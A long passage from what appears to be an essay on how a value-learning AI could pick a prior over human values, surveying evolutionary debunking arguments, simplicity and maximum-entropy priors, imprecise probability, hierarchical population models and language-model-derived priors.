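In a later paper, Street compared the realist to someone who insists she has won the New York Lottery when her only reason is that she entered. Chappell (2012), in *Knowing What Matters*, replies that the comparison works only if every moral system must get roughly equal odds. Lottery tickets get equal odds because we know a chance mechanism picks the winner, but no such mechanism picked the moral truth. Chappell thinks it overwhelmingly more likely that pain is bad than that it is good, and finds nothing incoherent in starting from that belief. In an earlier blog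 post, *moral lottery* (2011), he allowed that some discoveries about the origin of our beliefs would undermine them, such as the discovery that an omniscient demon had designed them to be false.

Chappell's reply shows that Street can't take her odds from the lottery. But it doesn't yet defeat indifference, because Jaynes justified equal probabilities by equal information, which doesn't require a chance mechanism. So a defender of equal odds could ask us to set aside all our moral beliefs, and then claim that our remaining information favors neither "pain is good" nor "pain is bad".

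### With all moral beliefs set aside

Debunkers, as philosophers call those who argue in Street's way, ask us to assume nothing about morality, because they think it begs the question to defend our moral beliefs by relying on them. Katia Vavova, in *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking* (2014), argues that this request defeats their argument. If we may assume that pain is bad and survival is good, we can point out that evolution favours creatures that avoid pain and survive, so it pushed us in roughly the right direction. But if we can't assume anything about morality, it could be about anything, and "we have no sense of what the chances are that we are mistaken".

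Vavova argues in *The Limits of Rational Belief Revision* that the debunkers' argument fails at the premise that true moral beliefs differ from adaptive ones. Most of us accept this premise because we don't think anyone is obliged to have as many babies as possible, even if that would spread their genes. But that is itself a moral belief, and without any moral beliefs we couldn't say whether the true ones differ from the adaptive ones.

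Vavova considers an objection based on an example. A person who knows nothing of American politics tries to identify the 19th president by drawing a name from a hat that holds all 45 presidents' names. She can tell that her chance of being right is only 1/45, apparently without knowing anything about presidents. Vavova answers that the person knows a good deal, including that no magnetic force pulls her hand to the right name and that the draw doesn't determine who was president. Debunkers would need similar knowledge about evolution and moral truth.

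The same reasoning counts against equal odds. A person who has set aside every moral belief still knows that animals flee from pain and seek out pleasure. Swapping the words "pain" and "pleasure" makes this false, so the swap changes her information. She could ignore the difference if she knew that fleeing and seeking have no bearing on what is good, but that is also a moral belief, which she has set aside. Her ignorance therefore leaves her unable to tell whether the two views are symmetric.

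Vavova also separates the evolutionary argument from the appeal to long odds, which she regards as a much older kind of scepticism. There are infinitely many coherent sets of beliefs about the world, and we can't show that ours is the right one without relying on some of our beliefs. If that were enough to make us probably wrong, we would have to give up not only morality but also science, including the theory of evolution. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, reaches a similar verdict by assuming first that a certain normative claim is true and then that it is false. He argues that realists can answer Street in either case, and concludes that her dilemma adds nothing to the worries they already had.

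### Aliens and roulette

Koon (2024), in *Recalibrating Evolutionary Debunking*, defends the debunkers. He takes Vavova to assume that we can't show our beliefs about a subject to be unreliable unless we know or assume something about that subject, and he gives counterexamples. In one, a child hears about "morphic resonance fields" on television and asks her father whether she is a good judge of where they are. He says no, which gives her good reason to distrust her judgement even though she has no idea what the fields are.

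Koon also gives a moral example, in which we learn that sinister aliens implanted our moral instincts at birth to make us docile slaves and consumers. He thinks we should then become agnostic about morality and consider ourselves unreliable judges of it. Someone might object that this assumes docility isn't the highest good. Koon answers that suspending judgement leaves open the possibility that it is, without giving that possibility "significantly more weight than any other specific hypothesis" about morality.

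This relies on something very close to the principle of indifference, and the word "specific" matters because the result depends on how the possibilities are listed, as it did with the directions in which a pebble could move. If the agnostic spreads her probability evenly over a thousand specific hypotheses, docility gets 0.1%. If she spreads it evenly over "the aliens' values are roughly right" and "they aren't", the first gets 1/2, and she has no reason to think that she is probably mistaken.

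Koon's example is still persuasive, because hardly anyone would keep trusting instincts with that origin. But we can stop trusting a belief without assigning it a definite low probability, and a value learner that acts on expected value needs definite probabilities.

Koon also argues that evolution resembles roulette in important respects. This suggests a way to get a low probability that our values are right without assuming that all moral systems are equally likely to be true. If the q_i are all equal, as they would be if a fair wheel chose our values, the sum Σ q_i p_i is 1/N whatever the p_i are. With the four views about pain, people would have a 1/4 chance of being right even if "pain is bad" has a 0.97 probability of being true.

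But that 1/4 is the chance before anyone knows where the wheel stopped, and we know which view we hold. Since the wheel is unrelated to the truth, learning that it stopped at "pain is bad" leaves the probability of that view at 0.97. If it had stopped at "pain is good", people would hold a view with a 0.01 probability of being right.

Koon would object that the 0.97 comes from the moral beliefs under suspicion. He holds that we should estimate our reliability only from independent evidence, and the only independent figure here is 1/4. But people who follow this rule will give their own view a probability of 1/4 whichever view the wheel picked. They therefore treat the four views alike, as the principle of indifference requires. To apply the rule, someone must also decide how many slots the wheel has.

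### Equal weight for every moral theory

Suppose a designer, convinced by the debunkers, gives every moral theory the same probability. In *Evolution, Utilitarianism, and Normative Uncertainty*, Mogensen and MacAskill (2022) illustrate what can happen with a case in which an evil mastermind will electrocute two people unless you electrocute a third. Utilitarianism, which aims to maximise total well-being, favours electrocuting one to spare two. A deontological theory, on which harming someone as a means of protecting others is wrong, favours refusing. Mogensen and MacAskill score the favoured option 25 and the other 5 under each theory.

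If the designer lists one theory of each kind, the options tie. But some utilitarians think well-being consists of pleasure, and others think it consists of getting what one wants. If she lists these as two theories, utilitarianism's share rises to 2/3, although both versions give the same advice here. She could equally list three deontological theories that differ only about when one may break a promise.

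| Theories listed | Total probability of utilitarianism | Expected score for electrocuting | Expected score for refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One deontological, one utilitarian | 1/2 | 15 | 15 |
| One deontological, two utilitarian | 2/3 | 18.3 | 11.7 |
| Three deontological, one utilitarian | 1/4 | 10 | 20 |

Mogensen and MacAskill also split theories, but they keep each original theory's total probability the same. Their example is a person who is 70% confident of the deontological theory and 30% confident of utilitarianism, with a 1% doubt about whether pain matters at all. Combining the two questions gives four theories, with probabilities of 69.3%, 29.7%, 0.7% and 0.3%, and refusing still wins by about 19 to 11. If she gave the four theories equal weight instead, her doubt about pain would rise from 1% to 50%, and the options would tie.

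Writers on moral uncertainty have worried about how to count theories mainly because of My Favorite Theory, the rule that people should act on the theory they find most probable. Suppose someone gives utilitarianism 60% and deontology 40%. If we split utilitarianism into two versions with 30% each, deontology becomes her favourite. Mogensen and MacAskill, who cite earlier work by MacAskill and Toby Ord, call this dependence on "arbitrary choices about theory individuation" the rule's most troubling problem. Maximising the expected score avoids the problem as long as the versions of a theory together keep the credence it had before the split. If every theory on the list gets equal credence, splitting a theory increases its combined share, so maximising the expected score no longer avoids the problem.

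The designer could try to divide the probability among families of theories first and then within each family. She would then have to decide what makes a family, how many families deserve an equal share, and whether a theory that is utilitarian except for a few absolute prohibitions belongs in the utilitarian family.

If she includes every logically possible theory, she has a worse problem. One such theory is a version of utilitarianism in which pain is good and pleasure is bad. It reverses every recommendation of classical utilitarianism, so the two theories cancel out if they have equal weight. If each theory on the list has an opposite with the same probability, all options have the same expected score, as they did under a permutation-symmetric prior.

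Mogensen and MacAskill avoid this because they give pain-is-good utilitarianism a very low prior probability. They think it has "basically zero inherent plausibility" and that debunking arguments don't make it more plausible. If evolution explains why we think pain is bad, we should move some confidence to the view that pain doesn't matter and almost none to the view that it is good. They also think a debunking argument should never reduce our confidence in a belief to zero, partly because the argument itself may be unsound.

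The shift often makes little difference to what we should do. Suppose someone is now 70% confident of utilitarianism and 30% confident that pain is bad. If pain doesn't matter, both options score 15 under either theory, so that possibility favours neither. Electrocuting one person still scores higher overall, by 16.2 to 13.8. We can therefore take debunking seriously without moving to equal weights, but only if we start with a view about which moral theories are plausible.

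### What would the prior be about?

Realists can take a "prior over values" literally, as a set of probabilities for claims about what is good. They can even accept an objective prior. Chappell thinks there is a fact about which starting points are substantively rational, and that a rational person might start by provisionally taking it as given that pain is bad. On this view, a designer who started with equal odds for "pain is good" and "pain is bad" would be making a mistake, even if her beliefs were consistent. Chappell admits that there is no neutral test for the right starting point, so the designer has to rely on her own moral judgement.

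A realist designer must also decide whether a system that has found the moral truth should act on it when the user wants something else, and a prior can't settle that question. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) makes the related argument that the problem underlying Street's challenge concerns action rather than truth or reference.

Expressivists think that calling pain bad expresses an attitude instead of describing an independent fact, so it is less clear what the probabilities measure on their view. The probabilities might measure how firmly someone holds the attitude. Equal weights on "pain is bad" and "pain is good" would then express something like ambivalence about pain. That ambivalence is itself a moral attitude, and a rare one, so it is a poor candidate for a neutral starting point.

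Constructivists hold that what a person has reason to do depends on her own evaluative attitudes. On the version Street describes, it depends on the judgements she would make in reflective equilibrium, after bringing her judgements into line with one another. The user's true values can still differ from her present ones, since she may not have thought them through. But a prior over them is a prior about her psychology, so what she says and does is again direct evidence. Koon makes a similar point about standards of reasoning. If they depend on our minds and practices, we can learn about them through introspection, observation and testimony.

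Constructivism therefore turns the question of what is truly good back into the question of what people value, and the facts about parents and sick children again prevent us from swapping the labels. Chappell objects that if someone's judgements consistently favoured torture and survived her own scrutiny, constructivists would have to say that she really ought to torture. A system that aimed at what is good in this sense would have to help her, which many designers would dislike.

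## Do other formal rules avoid the choice?

Symmetry is only one formal rule for choosing a prior. A designer who wants to learn what people value, or what is truly good, could instead favour simple candidates, pick the utility function that adds least to her information, keep many priors at once, or represent ignorance without probabilities.

### Shorter descriptions, higher weights

A simplicity prior gives more weight to candidates with shorter descriptions. The usual measure is the Kolmogorov complexity K(u), the number of bits in the shortest computer program that outputs u. The candidate's weight is

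2^(−K(u))

so each extra bit halves it. Rathmanner and Hutter defend this prior for hypotheses in general and call it "completely objective". It gives some weight to every hypothesis that a program can describe, which comes close to Russell's demand, and it also settles how much.

Oesterheld (2018), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, suggests this prior for utility functions. He models the world as a grid of cells that change by fixed rules, and asks which utility function to ascribe to a pattern of cells. Bayes' rule favours a function u if it is simple and if a roughly rational agent trying to maximise u would probably have chosen that pattern. Oesterheld treats simplicity as a canonical choice for the prior but concedes that the prior is "ultimately subjective".

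A simplicity prior works better than equal weights for the pebble that can move in eight directions. Describing a user who most wants it to move north takes about three more bits than describing one who likes all directions equally, because three bits pick out one direction in eight. Each of the eight users with a favorite direction therefore gets about an eighth of the weight of the user without one, and together they only double the total weight on users who care about the pebble. With a thousand directions, each would need about ten extra bits, and the total would still only double. Rathmanner and Hutter say that, in general, such regrouping leaves the prior approximately unaffected.

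But the length of a program depends on the programming language. In a language with short words for people and illnesses, "the child recovers" takes few bits. In a language that can refer only to the positions of particles, describing a child's recovery takes far more bits than describing a pebble moving a metre, so the prior gives far more weight to a user who cares most about pebbles than to a devoted parent.

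Defenders answer that changing the language changes a candidate's complexity by at most a constant. A program in one language runs in another if we put a compiler in front of it, so the two complexities differ by at most the compiler's length. This does limited harm to prediction. Rathmanner and Hutter's bound on a system's total prediction error is K ln 2, where K is the complexity of the true hypothesis, so a language that makes the true hypothesis 20 bits longer adds about 14 to the bound, however long the system goes on predicting. The harm can be permanent when the candidates are values. Making one candidate 20 bits longer relative to another changes the odds between them by a factor of about a million, and if both predict the same behaviour, observing that behaviour can't reverse the change.

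Philosophers also disagree about whether simpler hypotheses deserve more weight. Daniel Herrmann argued that results in learning theory don't justify the preference, because equally efficient algorithms favour the most complex hypotheses. Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, reply that such "Anti-Occam" algorithms are impossible. But they defend algorithms that favour simplicity on pragmatic grounds, which aren't enough to justify an objective prior.

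### Universal priors that misbehave

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how much harm a poor choice of language can do. They studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that puts a simplicity prior on all computable environments and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. Their priors are over environments, not value functions, but the problem also comes from the choice of language.

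In one of their languages, every program starts with a string of m bits, one for each of the agent's first m actions. Suppose the agent always chooses between two actions. Wherever the bit is 1, the environment receives the opposite of the action the agent took. All strings are equally probable, so the environment receives every sequence of actions with the same probability whatever the agent does. If the agent lives for only m steps, it has no reason to prefer one policy to another. Leike and Hutter call this the indifference prior.

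Their "dogmatic prior" makes the agent follow an arbitrary policy, such as doing nothing. One version puts about 99% of the weight on an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but gives a reward of 0 forever once the agent departs from it. The other 1% goes to an ordinary simplicity prior. Both parts predict the same observations as long as the agent follows the policy, so the weights never change. If rewards run from 0 to 1, departing from the policy has an expected value below 0.01. The agent will therefore follow the policy whenever it expects more than 0.01 from doing so, and it never finds out that the punishment isn't real.

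Both languages look contrived, so one might allow only natural languages, meaning those with short compilers to and from an agreed reference language. Leike and Hutter answer that this just moves the choice to the reference language. The restriction might not even exclude the dogmatic prior, because by their figures a program for the ordinary language needs only 7 extra bits to run in the dogmatic one, and the compiler in the other direction can also be short if the policy is simple. They report that Markus Müller tried to identify natural machines by letting machines simulate one another, with short compilers more probable. He looked for a distribution over machines that this process leaves unchanged, but none exists. Rathmanner and Hutter admit that it is circular to choose the most natural machine as the standard of what is natural, though they expect the choice to make little practical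 difference.

A designer could adapt the indifference prior to value functions by taking an ordinary programming language and adding one bit at the start of every program, which determines whether to swap the labels of the child's recovery and the $100. She then weights each program by its length and adds up the weights of all the programs that produce the same value function. Every value function now has exactly the same weight as its swapped version, so weighting by simplicity produces the symmetry between labels that it was supposed to replace.

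### Splitting behaviour into rewards and planning

People make mistakes, so a system built to learn their values must also infer how they plan. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns a reward function into a policy, and it contains all of the person's rationality and biases. To make the task as easy as they can, they assume that the system already has the person's policy and only has to find a pair (p, R) that produces it.

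Any reward function can belong to such a pair, because a planner might ignore the reward and produce the policy anyway. Perhaps simplicity could pick out the sensible pair. Mindermann and Armstrong describe four others that compete with it:

| Planner | Reward function | What a system that accepts the pair would want |
|---|---|---|
| Produces her policy whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Nothing in particular |
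| Picks the highest immediate reward | 1 for any action she actually takes, 0 for the rest | For her to go on acting as she does |
| Picks the lowest immediate reward | −1 for any action she actually takes, 0 for the rest | For her to act differently |
| Treats each reward function as the sensible planner treats its negative | The negative of the sensible one | The opposite of what she wants |

A short program can apply a planner to a reward function, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy it produces. Each of the top three pairs in the table takes only a few more bits to describe than the policy, so all three are close to the simplest possible. The two minus signs in the bottom pair cancel, so that pair is about as simple as the sensible one.

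Mindermann and Armstrong prove this for languages in which the basic operations, such as changing a sign or finding the highest number, have short programs. They need some such condition because one could always invent a language in which the string "0" stands for the sensible pair.

They only conjecture that the sensible pair is more complex than the absurd ones. One of their reasons comes from an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A sensible pair has to specify how much of each price was bias, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The policy contains the prices but doesn't separate out the bias. People also disagree about what counts as bias, and the same person may change their mind after hearing an argument. If all this makes the sensible pair 100 bits longer than an absurd one, the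 absurd one gets about 10³⁰ times as much weight.

The conjecture is open to doubt. If a planner and a reward function do produce the user's behaviour, the shortest description of her behaviour may already contain both. The absurd pairs build on that description, so they would then be slightly longer than the sensible pair. The argument also seems to prove too much. One could split physics just as absurdly, by putting the whole history of the universe into the initial conditions and making the laws trivial, yet physicists do well by preferring simple theories.

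The comparison with physics helps less than it seems to. A physicist who only wants to predict events loses nothing by using an odd split that predicts the same ones, but a value learner does, because it goes on to maximise the reward function it has found. *Preferences as an instinctive stance*, a follow-up to the razor paper, draws a similar distinction between treating something as having beliefs and goals in order to predict it, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, and treating a person as having preferences in order to satisfy them. Simplicity may be a good guide for predicting behaviour but a poor one for satisfying preferences.

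The reversed pair remains a problem even if the conjecture is false. Suppose the two minus signs add three bits to the reversed pair, giving it an eighth of the sensible pair's weight. The weighted average of the two reward functions is then 7/9 of the sensible one, so a system that uses only these two will still do what the user wants. But in a language where the basic planner minimizes reward, the reversed pair could be three bits shorter than the sensible one. The average would then be −7/9 of the sensible reward function, and the system would keep the child ill.

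Other measures of simplicity don't remove the difficulty. An appendix to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* shows that similar results hold when a program's running time is counted as well as its length. Limiting the complexity of the reward function alone favours the planner-reward pair whose reward is always 0, and limiting the complexity of the planner alone favours the pair whose planner picks the highest immediate reward. Mindermann and Armstrong argue that requiring the two to be about equally complex, as some people had suggested, doesn't help either, because one can mix absurd pairs, using one in some situations and another in the rest.

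Mindermann and Armstrong don't conclude that learning values is hopeless, since people often agree about one another's mistakes and so must share assumptions about what others want and how they plan. They call these "normative assumptions" and argue that observation alone can't supply them.

### The utility function with the most entropy

Jaynes's principle of maximum entropy requires a baseline when we apply it to probabilities over value functions. Abbas (2006), in *Maximum Entropy Utility*, applies it to the utility function itself. He rescales the function to run from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best. The steps from each outcome up to the next are never negative and add up to 1, just like probabilities, so he can calculate their entropy. If Δ_i is the size of step i, it is

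−Σ_i Δ_i ln Δ_i

Abbas chooses the utility function with the highest entropy among those that fit what he knows about a person's preferences. If he knows only how she ranks the outcomes, this makes the steps in utility from each outcome to the next equal.

Suppose the user ranks her child's recovery first, the $100 second and the pebble's movement last. With equal steps between them, the money has a utility of 1/2, which would mean she is equally happy with $100 or a 50% chance of her child's recovery. If we list the pebble's eight directions separately, and she ranks them all below the money, there are nine steps and the money's utility rises to 8/9. She would now supposedly take $100 over an 85% chance that her child recovers. Abbas also derives the equal steps from the principle of indifference, by treating all the utility functions that fit the ranking as equally likely and averaging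 them.

For a quantity such as money, the slope of the utility function takes the place of the steps. Suppose we know only that the amounts run from $1,000 to $100,000 and that the person prefers more to less. Entropy is highest when utility rises in a straight line with money, so an even chance of $1,000 or $100,000 is worth as much to her as $50,500 for certain. But if we measure money by its logarithm, entropy is highest when utility rises in a straight line with log money, and the same gamble is worth only $10,000.

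Abbas calls the straight line unbiased because it makes the person neither risk-averse nor risk-seeking. But risk neutrality also depends on the scale, since someone who is neutral about risks to log money is averse to risks to money. Lazzati and Metelli ran into a similar difficulty when a flat prior over rewards turned out to be uneven over policies.

More evidence need not make the two versions agree. Abbas treats each choice the person makes as a further condition on her utility function. Suppose she takes $20,000 for certain rather than the gamble, so that $20,000 must have a utility of at least 1/2. The version based on money must change to meet this condition, but the version based on log money already gives $20,000 a utility of 0.65 and doesn't change. The first version then gives $50,500 a utility of 0.69, while the second gives it 0.85.

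The method suits cases where the ranking is obvious and some utilities are available. In one of Abbas's examples, a party host has stated her utilities for several sums between $0 and $100, and the method joins these points with straight lines. A value learner doesn't know the ranking, which Abbas takes as given. The method would also give it a single utility function instead of probabilities over many. A system that took this function as certain would assign no value to asking the user.

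### Keeping every prior

A designer who can't justify any single prior could use a whole set of them, as Stewart's planner did when dividing income between two people. This approach is known as imprecise probability, and Wyeth and Hutter (2025) describe the usual arguments for it in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. We may know too little to determine a probability distribution, and the truth may be missing from our list of hypotheses. A single probability also may not show how much we know. Someone might give heads a probability of 1/2 because a coin has landed heads half the time in a million tosses, or because she knows nothing about the coin. With a set of priors, the probability in the second case can range from 0 to 1.

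The set of all priors is attractive because, unlike any single prior, it stays the same however we relabel, split or rescale the outcomes. The pebble's eight directions don't change it, and neither do the competing symmetries Norton used to rule out any single distribution.

A system that keeps every prior never learns. Suppose the user picks the outcome she prefers nine times in ten, and has chosen her child's recovery over $100 n times. Each choice multiplies the odds that she prefers the recovery by 9, so a prior that starts at odds of r/9ⁿ ends at odds of r. The set contains such a prior for every r, so even after a thousand choices, the probability that she prefers the recovery still ranges from 0 to 1. Leaving out the priors that start at exactly 0 or 1 doesn't help, because others start as close to 0 or 1 as we like.

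Judging acts by the worst case doesn't avoid this problem. Suppose an act scores 1 if it gives the user what she prefers and 0 if it doesn't, and the system ranks acts by their lowest expected score under any prior in the set. Then giving the child her medicine and pouring it away both have a worst case of 0, however often the user has chosen the child's recovery.

The system could instead try to minimise regret, the amount by which its policy falls short of the best one. Mindermann and Armstrong apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to this case. If the reward function could be anything, every policy has some reward function for which its regret is at least half the largest possible. If the only two acts are giving a child her medicine and withholding it, the system can keep its worst-case regret to half the maximum by tossing a coin.

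To learn, the system needs a smaller set. One option is to require every ranking of the three outcomes to have some minimum probability. The table shows the lowest probability that any prior in the set then gives to the user's preferring the recovery to the money:

| Times she has chosen the recovery | No minimum | Minimum of one in a million | Minimum of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.0003% | 3% |
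| 1 | 0% | 0.003% | 22% |
| 3 | 0% | 0.2% | 96% |
| 6 | 0% | 61% | 99.99% |

Suppose the system can also do nothing, which always scores 1/2. If it judges by the worst case, it gives the child her medicine after two choices when the minimum is 1%, after six when the minimum is one in a million, and never when there is no minimum. So the designer has to choose the minimum, and her choice depends on how she counts outcomes. If she lists the pebble's eight directions separately, there are 3,628,800 rankings, and even a minimum of one in a million for each would add up to more than 1.

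Wyeth and Hutter extend AIXI from rewards to other utility functions, and their own set comes from a gap in AIXI's predictions. Some hypotheses in AIXI's prior stop making predictions at some point, so the probabilities of what comes next can add up to less than 1. Researchers have often interpreted the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter consider treating it as total ignorance about what comes next. The set then contains every distribution that divides the missing probability among the possible continuations, and a formula called the Choquet integral gives the lowest expected utility in the set. Suppose the predictions have a total probability of 0.9 and an average utility of 6, while the missing 0.1 could lead to any utility from 0 to 10. The lowest expected utility is 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 0 = 5.4.

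This approach gives AIXI's standard value function when rewards are never negative and can be zero, and in some cases it makes values easier to compute than interpreting the missing probability as death does. But Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that treating the missing probability as ignorance doesn't by itself justify judging by the worst case. Their agent also already has a utility function from its designers, so it is ignorant only about what it will observe. And the amount of missing probability depends on the simplicity weights, which depend on the choice of language.

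### Ignorance without probabilities

Norton concludes that no probability distribution can represent complete ignorance. He proposes instead that a completely ignorant person has the same degree of belief, I, in every claim that could be true or false. Only logical truths and contradictions get different degrees.

He argues that such a person should believe any claim exactly as much as its negation. In his illustration, she is about to receive a coded message and learns that the sender will use a different code book, in which each message means the opposite. If she knows nothing about the subject, this gives her no reason to believe any of the messages more or less than before. Norton also assumes that a claim deserves at least as much belief as anything that implies it. Applied to the user's ranking, these two assumptions lead to a single degree of belief:

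1. "A ranks first" implies "A ranks above B", so it gets no more belief than "A ranks above B".
2. "A ranks above B" gets the same belief as "A doesn't rank above B".
3. "A doesn't rank above B" implies "A doesn't rank first", so it gets no more belief than "A doesn't rank first".
4. "A doesn't rank first" gets the same belief as "A ranks first".

The chain ends with the claim it started from, so all four claims must get the same degree of belief. Probabilities can't satisfy this, because A, B and C would each have a probability of 1/2 of ranking first, for a total of 3/2.

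Norton's proposal handles the counting problem well. It assigns the degree I to the claim that some move of the pebble comes first, whether we list one move or eight. A system in this state also could not conclude, as the value learner did, that a user who prefers $100 to a pebble's moving probably prefers $100 to her child's recovery.

He rejects the set of all priors as a substitute because it changes if we swap every claim with its negation. Suppose A, B and C each have a 1/3 probability of ranking first. After the swap each gets 2/3, and these numbers aren't probabilities because they add up to 2. This is a smaller fault than the failure to learn, since the range for each claim still runs from 0 to 1 after the swap.

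But a value learner can't act on Norton's state, because I isn't a number it could use to weight the candidates' scores. Norton describes the state as "resistant to both addition and Bayesian updating". He says it can arise in real problems, since it fits certain physical systems whose past doesn't determine their behaviour.

Without expected values, the system could still choose an act that is at least as good as the alternatives under every candidate. But Russell requires the candidates to include every logically possible preference, including that of a user who wants her child to stay ill. Some candidate will therefore count against giving the medicine, and another against pouring it away.

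## Can the prior come from evidence about people?

A value learner needs weights on its candidates before it can act, and none of the formal rules supplies them without a further choice. A designer could base the weights on evidence about other people. Suppose the system has already served a hundred users, and 90 of them ranked their child's recovery (A) above $100 (B). Those rankings are evidence about the next user's values, even if the system has no information about that user in particular.

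Let θ be the share of the population that ranks A above B. The system doesn't know θ, so it needs probabilities for θ as well, and we can start by spreading them evenly from 0 to 1. After the hundred users, Bayes' rule gives a density proportional to

θ⁹⁰(1 − θ)¹⁰

The probability that the next user ranks A above B is the average of θ under this density:

(90 + 1) / (100 + 2) ≈ 89.2%

This is a hierarchical model. Its lower level contains each user's values, its upper level describes how those values vary in the population, and Bayes' rule updates both. The system uses what it learns about the population as its prior for the next user, if it has no information that sets her apart. Under impartial culture, where each person's ranking is an independent draw, the probability would still be 1/2.

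The same method removes the strange inference from the first example. Suppose the hundred rankings were 88 ABC, 2 ACB, 8 BAC and 2 BCA, where C is the pebble moving. If we start by treating all possible shares of the six rankings as equally likely, the next user ranks A above B with probability 93/106, or 87.7%. If she then takes $100 over having the pebble move, the probability rises to 88.1%. With equal weights on the rankings, the same choice lowered it from 1/2 to 1/3.

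A user with unusual values can still correct the system. If people pick the outcome they prefer nine times in ten, the 89.2% falls to 47.9% after she chooses the $100 over her child's recovery once, and to 9.3% after she does so twice.

Perhaps the ten users who preferred the money had children with only a cold. Suppose 60 of the hundred had a seriously ill child and all ranked the recovery first, while the other 40 had a child with a cold and 30 of them ranked it first. Calculating separately for each group gives 98.4% and 73.8%. Each figure fits its group better than 89.2% does, but is based on fewer people. A hierarchical model can add a level for groups, so that the data also determine how much groups differ and how heavily evidence about one group should count for another.

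### Six principles and twenty agents

*Learning a commonsense moral theory* (Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2017) uses a model with group norms to explain how children could learn a moral outlook from a few ambiguous examples of what adults do. Each agent in the model puts weights on six principles: concern for oneself, kin, one's own group, all people, those with whom one has a mutual relationship, and members of a wider cooperative community. How much an agent cares about someone is the sum of the weights on the principles that apply to that person, plus any personal attachment. A brother, for example, counts both as kin and as one of all people.

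The model draws each agent's weights from a bell curve centered on the norm of the agent's group. The learner isn't given these norms, so it infers them together with the individual weights.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested this on a simulated society of 20 agents in two groups, not on human data. Listing how much each agent cares about each of the others would take 380 numbers, while describing each agent with six weights takes 120. The learner observed between 500 and 2,000 decisions, such as whether an agent gave up some welfare so that another could gain more. Most of the decisions came from the learner's own kin and group. The learner quickly inferred these agents' moral theories but remained quite uncertain about the other group's.

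The principles also allow predictions about strangers. A system that had learned that the user gives some weight to all people would expect her to prefer the recovery of a neighbour's child to the movement of a second pebble, even if it had never seen her make a choice involving either. Under a permutation-symmetric prior, it couldn't form that expectation even after seeing ten thousand of her other choices. But the model can do this only because its designers gave it principles that concern people's welfare, and pebbles have none. It learns only the weights from the data. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues describe a trade-off in which a machine with too little built-in structure learns slowly and generalises badly, while one with too much may be unable to represent the variety of people's real moral views.

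### Values without precedents

Population data can also show which values go together. If people who like one band tend to like another, a music service can predict that a fan of the first will enjoy the second before she has heard it. De Font-Reaulx, in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives Spotify as an example of this but doubts that the method extends to all of human life. Many values depend so closely on a person's circumstances that nobody else's case is a reliable precedent, and outcomes that have never happened have no precedents.

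If a person valued everything according to a simple principle, such as how much pleasure it brings, we could infer the rest of their values from knowing many of them. But people care about fast cars, freedom of speech, the survival of the tiger and a proof of Fermat's last theorem, which have no obvious common measure.

We can fill some of these gaps by using instrumental links between values. Nobody has shown an attitude to a catastrophe of a completely new kind, but de Font-Reaulx argues that we can predict people's attitude to it from the damage it would do to things they already care about. To make such predictions, a system has to model why people want things. If it observes a woman getting a flu vaccine and infers that she finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself, it can't predict that she wants to avoid the flu, and it might offer her vaccines against diseases that no longer exist.

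For outcomes that people value for their own sake, a system still needs some other source of knowledge about people.

### Asking a language model

Language models learn from a vast amount of human writing, so a designer could ask one what people are likely to want. *Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, 2026) tests this on seven datasets of people's choices, from train journeys to credit cards. Because a value function has no natural scale, the model states most preferences in money. For example, given a Swiss commuter's age, income and a few other facts, it estimates how many francs she would pay to save an hour of travel. A formula turns the model's answers into the centre of a bell-shaped prior over the weights she gives to time, cost and other factors. Bayes' rule then updates this prior as she makes choices.

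The table shows how often each prior correctly predicted the choices of 100 test users before the system had seen any of their choices. The prior in the last column comes from a hierarchical model of other users' choices. Both informed priors also use facts about each user.

| Choices | Uninformed prior | Language model's prior | Prior from other users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trips in London | 21.6% | 61.9% | 78.3% |
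| Swiss intercity travel | 25.8% | 62.5% | 70.3% |
| New cars, US | 33.6% | 52.3% | 64.1% |
| New cars, China | 36.3% | 43.6% | 50.1% |
| Petrol or electric car | 48.5% | 53.5% | 66.0% |
| Beer | 35.1% | 48.2% | 54.0% |
| Credit cards | 51.0% | 62.7% | 74.5% |

The uninformed prior treats each feature as equally likely to attract or repel the user. On the two travel datasets it did worse than random guessing, which would be right about 25% of the time in London and 35% in Switzerland. Arcanjo and colleagues explain that averaging over such a prior favours options with extreme features. If travel time were the only feature, and people were as likely to enjoy delay as to dislike it, the slowest option would rank first half the time. A prior that favours neither direction for any feature can therefore still produce definite and mistaken predictions about what the user will do.

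The language model's prior was better than the uninformed one on every dataset, but the hierarchical model overtook it after a modest survey. Arcanjo and colleagues found that, by accuracy, this took at most about six people on every dataset except beer, where it took about 65. By log-loss, a score that also penalises confident mistakes, it took between about six and forty. On three of the datasets, the uninformed prior caught up in accuracy after a single choice by the user.

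The model was also far too overconfident. When Arcanjo and colleagues asked it for a plausible range for each quantity, they had to widen the ranges about sixteenfold before learning with the resulting prior was as fast as with a fixed-width one. The model also provided little information about individuals. Adding the personal details helped a good deal with travel and beer, but accuracy on the other four datasets was slightly higher without them.

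The two car surveys asked American and Chinese buyers the same questions. The language model's prior improved on the uninformed prior by 18.7 percentage points in the US but only 7.3 in China, where its log-loss was worse than the uninformed prior's. Chinese buyers were probably harder to predict from any source, since the prior from other users' choices also gained less in China (13.8 points, compared with 30.5 in the US). The language model's smaller gain there therefore doesn't necessarily mean that it had less information about Chinese buyers.

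Language models have similar weaknesses when the question isn't about values. *OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) asked several models for priors over 178 statistics, such as the average weight of American adults with particular medical conditions. These priors were about as informative as five samples from the data, and the models' confidence was only weakly related to their accuracy. Starting from a model's prior still tended to produce better final estimates than starting from a flat one.

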